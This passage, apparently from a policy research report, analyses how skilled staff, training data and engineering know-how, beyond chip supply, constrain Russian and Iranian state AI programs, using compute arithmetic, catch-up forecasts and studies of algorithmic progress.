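# Talent, data and engineering know-how as limits on state AI programs

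## What a state needs besides compute to build an AI model

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, while a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. Further training can turn the same program into a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Arguments about which countries can build such models usually start from compute, meaning the arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, or the chips that supply them. This is reasonable because chips can be counted and export controls can restrict them. But a state also needs people to collect text, choose settings and notice, at any hour, when a training run has gone wrong.

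Russia and Iran are both under sanctions and short of advanced chips, but chips may not be their only constraint. In both countries, the main AI developers are state bodies or companies that depend on the state. For example, the bank Sber, which makes the chatbot GigaChat, is state-owned. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kiselev (2026) calls such projects niche products aimed largely at the state sector, and blames the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists for a widening technological gap. Kiselev says that Iran's technology boom in the 2010s ended when members of the elite took over the successful firms and many entrepreneurs gave up. This is an economist's argument about institutions and doesn't measure any model's performance, but it implies that more chips alone would not close the gap. It leaves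 open how much people, knowledge and data hold these two states back beyond their lack of compute.

### Text and trial runs

Building a model starts with text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one build from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, the US research institute that led it, released the data, code and logs along with the models. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion documents. The team then added academic PDFs, code and mathematics, which brought the pool to about 9 trillion tokens, and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from it.

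Text and judgement are the scarce inputs in preparing training data. Olmo's language filter kept only English, and a team that wants Persian has to apply the same filtering process to far less text. The work also requires staff. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists seven people for acquiring the base model's data, compared with five for all of the training work.

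It is hard to work out by reasoning alone which text to train a model on, and in what proportions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, reports in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that scientific preprints do not produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though they look like ideal training material. Teams therefore run ablations, which are small training runs that change one thing at a time. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources, then fitted a regression that predicts test results from the blend and used it to find the proportions for the real run.

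Trial runs add up. For SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face spent 276,480 chip-hours on the main run and another 161,280 on ablations and debugging, including a restart after the first trillion tokens. At companies the balance tips much further. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody released. (These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably lower.)

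Know-how can substitute for compute because a team that already knows what works can skip the experiments needed to find out. If nothing else mattered, developers behind the leaders should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

### Pretraining and the arithmetic of compute

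Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, the one in which the model learns to predict text. A simple rule gives its cost in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The program then works backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change, which takes another 4. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* splits these 4 into 2 for calculating the corrections to the parameters and 2 for calculating the signal that passes back to earlier layers.

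The European Commission's guidelines on its AI law give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and one of its tiny trial models (30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens) to about a two-millionth of that. The research group Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which the US company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10²⁶ FLOP, and extrapolates that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

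Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The rule should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token passes through. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate the figure more than thirtyfold. All such numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database, allows a factor of three either way even for entries labeled confident.

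A state also needs engineers who can use its chips efficiently. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the hardware's peak speed, according to Epoch AI, because chips wait for memory and for each other. The training run for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model reached about 41%. A team at 30% would need over a third more chip time to train the same model, and outside observers would likely think it lacked chips rather than engineers.

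Olmo's pretraining, with two short specialised stages at the end, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including crashes. Getting to the first reasoning model took 56 days in all, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That cost covers only applying a finished recipe, which Ettinger and colleagues had worked out beforehand on smaller models. Few people work at this stage, and their jobs are specific. The German-English model's training list has five people, who tuned the links between chips, watched the run for instability and did what the list calls "emergency debugging".

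### Post-training and serving

A freshly pretrained model does little besides continue text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. Usually the model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises by reinforcement learning, attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct results. The data sets are far smaller than in pretraining, but someone has to make them or generate them with another model, and the methods are less settled. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times because theory gave them little guidance on settings, and they lost at least one day in five of their final reinforcement learning to unstable runs.

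The number of experts a state needs depends on how ambitious its program is. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company's account of its own work, describes one researcher following an open recipe to reproduce the core stages within weeks on one multi-chip server. DeepSeek's much larger procedure trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, then merges them through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of stronger ones. That requires software for running many teacher models at once, recovering interrupted jobs, and giving agents safe computers to practise on.

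The last step is serving users. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, because there is no backward pass, but it needs a lot of memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that a mixture-of-experts model with many simultaneous users must read nearly all its parameters from memory on each pass, even though each token uses only some of them. Even at half a byte each, 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, ten times what an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Better engineering can reduce both arithmetic and memory use. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger new model needs 27% of its predecessor's arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for storing what it has already read. For a state with few chips, engineers who can achieve such savings can substitute for a lot of hardware.

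### What "catching up" can mean

People use the phrase "build an AI model" for at least three different goals. The talent and data needed differ so much between these goals that a forecast is hard to use unless it specifies the goal.

The hardest goal is to match the current frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date. No one has published full instructions for the newest methods, so a team has to discover them or reconstruct them from hints while the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through invention, copying or distillation. Only invention could put them ahead, but the richer companies probably also have better researchers. Distillation looks the most useful, perhaps reducing the compute needed several-fold. Copying has limited benefit because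 even a team that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. DeepSeek, which has some of the strongest engineers outside the leading US companies, estimates that it lags the frontier by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning tests.

A second goal is to reach a fixed level of capability by training from scratch, starting from random values rather than another developer's model. That level stays the same while knowledge of how to reach it keeps spreading. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that a "usable" national model would cost $8–14 million to train on H100s, or $19–32 million on the older A100s, compared with hundreds of millions to billions for a frontier system. The study counts a model as usable if it is good enough for key applications,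 which is a much lower bar than the frontier.

Building a model can take very few people. Hugging Face's training playbook estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, with a few more for each additional field, such as post-training or other languages. Those people would presumably need to have done it before. According to the playbook, teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and pass on mainly by working together, and written instructions convey only part of it. A state also needs data. A newcomer can download Olmo's English text, but it can't get trillions of tokens of Persian, because that much has never been written.

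The easiest goal is to field a capability by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and train further. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes this as a form of building that is far cheaper than starting from raw data. The downloaded model already has the general knowledge that is expensive to produce. The state still needs local text and examples, usually billions of tokens rather than trillions, and a team that can do post-training.

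That team still has to be good. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which adapts open models to Thai, warns that the engineering in standard post-training pipelines can be too much for a small group. *Thomson* (2026) goes further, arguing that a country's control over its AI now depends on technical ability rather than on the capital to train from scratch. It adds that adaptation has usually improved a model's skills in one area while weakening them in others. *Thomson* presents a method for fixing this, so its emphasis on technique may be self-interested. Still, it seems right on the basic point that once the parameters are free, money for a huge pretraining run is no longer the obstacle.

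A state that adapts open models also depends on when other developers release them. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in open models in less than a year. The state would then trail the frontier by roughly that period plus the time its own team needs. The lag stays that short only as long as foreign companies keep publishing their models, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, one of the main Chinese publishers, has shown signs of moving away from open releases.

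A state program can have all three goals even when no ministry trains a model. Lu and colleagues count state-owned enterprises, and private firms that a government can steer, as builders, which fits Russia and Iran well. This broad definition also makes the two countries' progress easy to misread. A Russian ministry that runs an adapted Chinese model can use the model's capabilities for its own purposes, but this is weak evidence that anyone in Moscow could have trained it.

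## Forecasts that predict catch-up from compute

Forecasts of when a lagging state will catch up usually start from the falling cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these examples and presents a simple model of how falling costs affect the gap between rich and poor developers.

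### The access effect and the performance effect

The model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, at a rate that depends on the chips for sale. Those operations then produce a performance p, at a rate that depends on the methods:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips and better methods make each dollar go further over time. The spending needed to reach a given performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Developers also get more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender therefore moves ahead while others catch up to its earlier performance.

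They illustrate this with three developers and an unspecified "Capability X". The largest investor reaches X first. After further efficiency gains, a mid-sized developer can train a model with X, and later an individual can too. By then the largest investor has gone well past X. A commentary in Just Security applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek's cheap models, arguing that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could go much further if they used the same efficiency gains on their much larger clusters.

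The leader's advantage shrinks only on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute would not make them much more useful. A state can reasonably hope to catch up on a task like that.

Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that every developer benefits equally from efficiency gains, that developers can use only the models they train themselves, and that there is enough training data. They note that a large compute budget doesn't guarantee a powerful model because training also requires talented researchers, but their equations don't include a term for those researchers.

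The assumption of equal benefit matters most for Russia and Iran, and Pilz and colleagues call it unrealistic. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that as companies stopped publishing, efficiency gains came to spread mainly through employees changing jobs. A country that specialists are leaving gains little this way, because an engineer who moves from Moscow to California takes knowledge out of Russia, and presumably few people with experience at a frontier company move the other way.

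The model can still make such states look close to the frontier. In a shorter version of the paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) expect well-resourced actors, such as authoritarian states, to be able to train models much closer to the frontier than individuals can. This is probably right about money, but it is little help in judging a state that has the money and lacks the methods.

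### What a fixed budget can reach

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, trained on limited budgets, will eventually perform almost as well as the best, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially and smaller developers' spending does not. This is because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), finds that whether the gap narrows depends on how one measures capability.

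By their estimates, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, the efficiency gained from algorithms and data by 2.8, and frontier developers' investment by 3.0. Multiplying all three gives the growth of the frontier's effective compute (training compute times the efficiency of the methods), about 11.4-fold a year. A developer on a fixed budget gets only the first two, or about 3.8-fold. Since ln 3.8 ÷ ln 11.4 is about 0.55, it moves at 55% of the frontier's speed. If the two start level, after ten years the fixed-budget developer is where the frontier was after five and a half, and the lag in years keeps growing.

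The lag in usefulness might still shrink. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance P "meek" if the difference between the two developers goes to zero in the long run, for any starting compute C₀ and any growth rates b > a > 1:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Every measure with an upper limit is provably meek, meaning the leader's advantage on it eventually disappears, because both developers approach the limit. Under a mild condition on the shape of the curve, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. Very few useful quantities grow that slowly. For example, the length of task that an AI agent can complete has so far grown as a power of compute, so the leaders' advantage on it lasts.

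By one estimate in the paper, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At the growth rates above, error rates halve about every 1.8 years at the frontier and about every 3.4 years for the fixed-budget developer. If both developers' models now fail at one task in ten, then in ten years the frontier model would fail about once in 430 tasks and the fixed-budget model about once in 80. Their success rates would differ by only one percentage point, but the fixed-budget model would fail more than five times as often. That would hardly matter to a ministry that wants documents summarised, but it would matter for a programme that chains together hundreds of steps without supervision.

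For capabilities with an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can delay a rival but not hold it back permanently. This matters for dangerous uses where most of the harm comes once a model is good enough, such as automating a phishing campaign.

All of this assumes that hardware and efficiency gains reach every developer, which Fogelson and colleagues call "a simplification". They reply that meek measures still converge in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That is true, but convergence may take a very long time. If a state absorbs algorithmic progress at half the normal rate (in logarithms, so a factor of √2.8 a year instead of 2.8), it progresses at about 34% of the frontier's speed instead of 55%. If sanctions also stop it from buying better chips, the figure falls to about 21%. The theorem holds in each case, but anyone planning for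 the next decade would want to know which case applies.

### The wait for a fixed capability

A forecast for a particular capability needs only one line of arithmetic. Divide the compute that the capability requires today by the compute the state can afford, then count how many years of efficiency gains it takes to close the gap:

wait in years = ln(required ÷ affordable) ÷ ln(yearly fall in required compute)

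Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the scale at which Epoch AI places Grok-3. A hypothetical state program can afford 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the training run of the larger Olmo 3 model. If its budget stays fixed and the required compute falls threefold a year, the program must wait about 3.2 years (ln 33.3 ÷ ln 3) to close the 33-fold gap.

This formula assumes that the state trains models as well as the leading developers do. Inexperience can enter it in two places. If the state wastes four fifths of its compute on failed runs, poor settings and badly chosen data, it has to close a gap of a factor of 167 instead of 33. If it absorbs new methods at half the logarithmic rate, the compute it needs falls each year by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73, instead of 3.

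| The state's handicap | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 33.3 ÷ ln 3 | 3.2 years |
| Wastes four fifths of its compute | ln 167 ÷ ln 3 | 4.7 years |
| Absorbs new methods at half the rate | ln 33.3 ÷ ln 1.73 | 6.4 years |
| Both | ln 167 ÷ ln 1.73 | 9.3 years |

Wasting 80% of a national compute budget delays a capability by only about a year and a half. The delay would be the same if the capability took 10²⁷ FLOP. Slow absorption doubles the wait, however long it is, so it would add more than five years for the 10²⁷ FLOP capability.

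Ordinary bad engineering is mostly a fixed handicap. By this formula, a team that gets 30% of its chips' peak speed where a good team gets 50% loses less than half a year. This handicap should also shrink with practice, since a team learns from its own failed runs. Slow absorption is harder for a team to fix by itself, because people outside the team have the knowledge it lacks.

If a state learns every new method exactly one year late, its wait grows by only one year. The doubling requires a state that falls steadily further behind, so that after 6.4 years it is using methods that others had after 3.2. The delay seems unlikely to keep growing forever, because old methods end up in textbooks and open code, but continued growth is more plausible for the newest methods, which companies keep secret. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the delay is constant or growing, which a single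 comparison between two models can't show.

The threefold rate is only a rule of thumb. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that interval, the wait for a fully competent state ranges from five years to less than one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a higher figure for followers than for leaders, partly because of distillation, and settles on about twentyfold, which would make the wait 14 months. Uncertainty about the rate therefore affects the wait at least as much as wasting most of the compute does.

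Cheaper chips would also shorten the wait. If the state's fixed budget bought 1.36 times as much compute each year, the basic wait would fall from 3.2 to 2.5 years, and the wait with slow absorption would fall from 6.4 to 4.1 years. A sanctioned state may not get these lower prices, or may pay a smuggler's markup on them. It would then depend almost entirely on better methods to close the gap, which an isolated research community is worst placed to obtain.

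The 3.2-year wait is also only the time needed to match a fixed capability. At the rates Fogelson and colleagues use, the frontier's effective compute would grow more than 2,000-fold in that time, so the state would have caught up with a model that the leaders had long since replaced.

### When the model can be downloaded

Unlike the errors discussed so far, which make the forecast too optimistic about the state, the assumption that developers use only models they train themselves makes it too pessimistic, often by a larger margin. Pilz and colleagues list several ways a state can use a model it didn't train. It can pay for access over the internet, which the provider can monitor and cut off. It can also steal a model's parameters or download an open-weight model, which nobody can take back.

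Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In early December, it found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

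If an open model with the capability in the example appeared four months after the first closed one, and the state took another two months to adapt it, the wait would be six months, compared with 3.2 years in the training forecast, or 6.4 years with slow absorption. Most of the state's backwardness in training methods would no longer affect the estimate, but the state would still need post-training skills and chips to serve the model. Russian developers have already built on Chinese models in this way.

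The average lag may somewhat understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers probably tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. The lag also varies by field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model matches the scores that the best closed models reached over half a year earlier on cyber capabilities, which matter a good deal to both Russia and Iran. Even the longest of these lags is far shorter than the time either state would need to train a comparable model itself.

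Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. It finds that either kind can handle tasks of under eight hours, so the gap again depends on whether the measure is bounded or unbounded. A state that wants AI for office work or routine programming loses little by downloading an open model, but one that wants AI to carry out the longest possible autonomous projects stays behind.

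Governments could also cut off the supply of open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. If releases stopped everywhere, the state could keep using the last model it had downloaded. To get anything better, it would have to train its own model with whatever methods and people it had by then, so the training forecast would apply again.

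### Can people and compute replace each other?

The catch-up formula also assumes that compute can replace skill without limit. Under the formula, a state that wastes four fifths of its compute can make up for this with five times as many chips. How sanctions and emigration affect a national program depends partly on whether this assumption is true.

Economists describe the question with an elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far a firm shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes: if wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to workers rises by σ percent. With K for research compute, L for skilled labour and γ for the weight on compute, the usual formula for research output is

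F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), and either input can replace the other, but each further unit replaced takes more of the other input. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes σ = 1 for scientists and compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes.

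Suppose a state's chips and researchers are in balance, with equal weights, and it then acquires ten times as many chips but no more people. With σ at zero, its research output doesn't change. With σ at 1 it rises about 3.2-fold, and with σ at 2.58 about 4.6-fold. The same figures apply to ten times the people with the same chips. Under fixed proportions (σ at zero), smuggled chips add nothing to the output of a state that is short of engineers, and emigration does no damage to a state whose engineers are already waiting for chips. With high substitution, more chips or more engineers always raise output, and a state can make up for export controls by hiring.

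The value 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, these companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and people are good substitutes. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that people and compute are strict complements.

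Neither estimate is very reliable. They rest on 27 yearly observations of companies, with headcounts that mix researchers with other staff and some wages taken from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute over time, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never varies in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The assumption probably pushes that estimate toward zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests some better tests. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

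Whitfill and Wu also studied companies inventing new methods, while a lagging state is mostly reproducing old ones. For reproduction, both views probably hold, but at different levels of expertise. Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 implies that a state needs few experts to follow a known recipe. Once it has them, more chips probably help more than more people, but chips don't help much before then. A state with a full data centre and nobody who has completed a large training run can't catch up by buying five times the hardware, and its wait depends on how soon it can hire or train such people.

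## Statistical and experimental estimates of how much know-how matters

The catch-up formula needs two numbers that chip counts don't provide: how much compute a state's developers waste compared with experienced teams, and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed. Researchers have estimated both for the AI industry as a whole. Some compare hundreds of finished models and calculate how performance varies with compute, release date and developer. Others retrain small models with old and new methods and measure the difference.

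### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated training compute with the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens) and measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Then they fitted this equation:

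ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for lucky guesses, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period effect represents methods that the whole field adopts over time. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and all others are grouped into three pools by the average compute of their models. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

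The estimate for β is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score about 49%. To express the other effects in the same currency, Mertens and colleagues convert them into compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.692, which means that a developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute for a given score as one in late 2024. This averages about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rule of thumb that forecasters use. However, the effect was already 0.702 for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. With only the ten major developers in the sample, the coefficients imply a factor of about 2.2 over the whole span, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

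The same conversion produces a factor for each major developer, relative to the pool of developers with the smallest models. The ranges below are based on the published standard errors and do not include any uncertainty in β.

| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
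| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

Models from a single developer also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile from the same company. On a harder mathematics test, the ratio is 186. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, and the equation leaves 47% unexplained.

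### Compute at the frontier and below it

The best model of the first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute, and conclude that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, a much larger factor than even a know-how factor of 61.

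The 80–90% estimate is probably too high. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models, but the regression predicts a rise of 2.9 from the extra compute, 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from the difference between Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4.5 therefore did much worse than the equation predicts for its compute, probably because compute brings smaller returns at the top than a single β of 0.79 implies. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on just the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute, and there β is only 0.47. With the coefficients from that sample, compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, shared progress 0.8 and the difference between the two developers 0.7, so know-how contributes almost as much as compute. However, 61 models are too few to settle the question.

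The compute figures for the largest closed models are also guesses, taken from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is forty times 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's records, no model had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP until the month GPT-4.5 came out. Without the 16 models whose figures come from LifeArchitect.ai, compute is still the largest contributor to frontier progress, but by a smaller margin.

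Finally, the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't show how much compute they use to do this. When Mertens and colleagues included ten of them, frontier progress depended less on training compute. Leading models now generally work this way, so the study describes an older generation of models.

Know-how matters more when the target is modest and stays fixed. The first model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, Google's Flan-UL2, took 10²³·¹ FLOP. The smallest to do so later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, took 10²¹·⁴, about one fiftieth as much. With small developers included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the fiftyfold reduction about equally to shared progress and to developer effects. A state with a thousandth of the leaders' compute can't reach the frontier by becoming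 ten times as efficient, but that gain could put a fixed capability within its compute budget.

### What a developer effect measures

These factors probably don't measure skill. If they did, Microsoft's engineers would get 26 times as much out of each unit of compute as DeepSeek's, which is hard to believe given DeepSeek's strong results on limited hardware.

Part of the gap looks like a counting error. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the rule gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But the model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of those parameters for each token, and counting only those gives about 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP, an eighteenth as much. If every DeepSeek model in the data had the same error, correcting it would raise the company's factor from 2.3 to about 40. Some of its models are not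 mixtures of experts, so the right figure is presumably in between.

Microsoft and Nvidia benefit from compute that the regression leaves out. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text written by larger models, and Epoch AI cites them as an example of how synthetic data can cut training compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on about 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The data counts only the 10²¹·⁴ FLOP used for that retraining, but training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens took nearly 300 times as much. Such savings can be large enough to account for most of a developer effect. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI also cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

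Developers also differ in how closely they train for the exam. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the use of knowledge about test tasks during training, which is legitimate, unlike training on the actual questions. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, newer models appear to use compute better than older ones. After the researchers adjusted for this practice, old and new models followed the same scaling law. If that also holds for MMLU-Pro, some of the shared progress and some of the developer effects reflect only better exam preparation.

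The factors also vary greatly with the sample. Nvidia ranks first across all 809 models but last among the major developers' models with above-median compute, where the coefficients imply that DeepSeek is more than 100,000 times as efficient. No difference in engineering could be that large. Most likely the sample contains very few large Nvidia models, and they did badly on the test.

Many of the small developers in the comparison group take another company's model and train it a little further, so the 770 models in the leaderboard data are built on only 211 base models. The regression assigns each of these further-trained models the training tokens of its base model. Much of the small developers' apparent inefficiency may therefore have nothing to do with pretraining, which many of them never did.

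Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their developer effect covers data sets and teacher models as well as engineering. A state can download a teacher model, and tuning to a benchmark does little for its users. Experienced engineers are much harder to obtain, and the regression can't isolate their contribution to the differences between developers.

### Rerunning a decade of improvements

An experiment can separate causes that a regression mixes together, because the researcher changes one thing at a time. Earlier work on hundreds of language models estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that gain came from.

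In one set of experiments, researchers swapped out individual components of small Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The components included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule and the way the network keeps track of word order. Each change reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, plus the earlier switch to Transformers from an older kind of network called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. A state that adopts a list of published improvements should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the product of the reported reductions.

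Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). That brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They did not experiment with data, which may be the most important kind of know-how for a small program. Beren Millidge had argued for the importance of data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains overlap too, since using both reduced compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold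 a year.

The text collections are public, so a Russian or Iranian team can get most of this saving by downloading them, at least for English. But Patel and Han warn that careful text selection probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also think the main value of newer model recipes was to make very large training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect.

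### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the missing factor of 290, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell as a power of training compute C:

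- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

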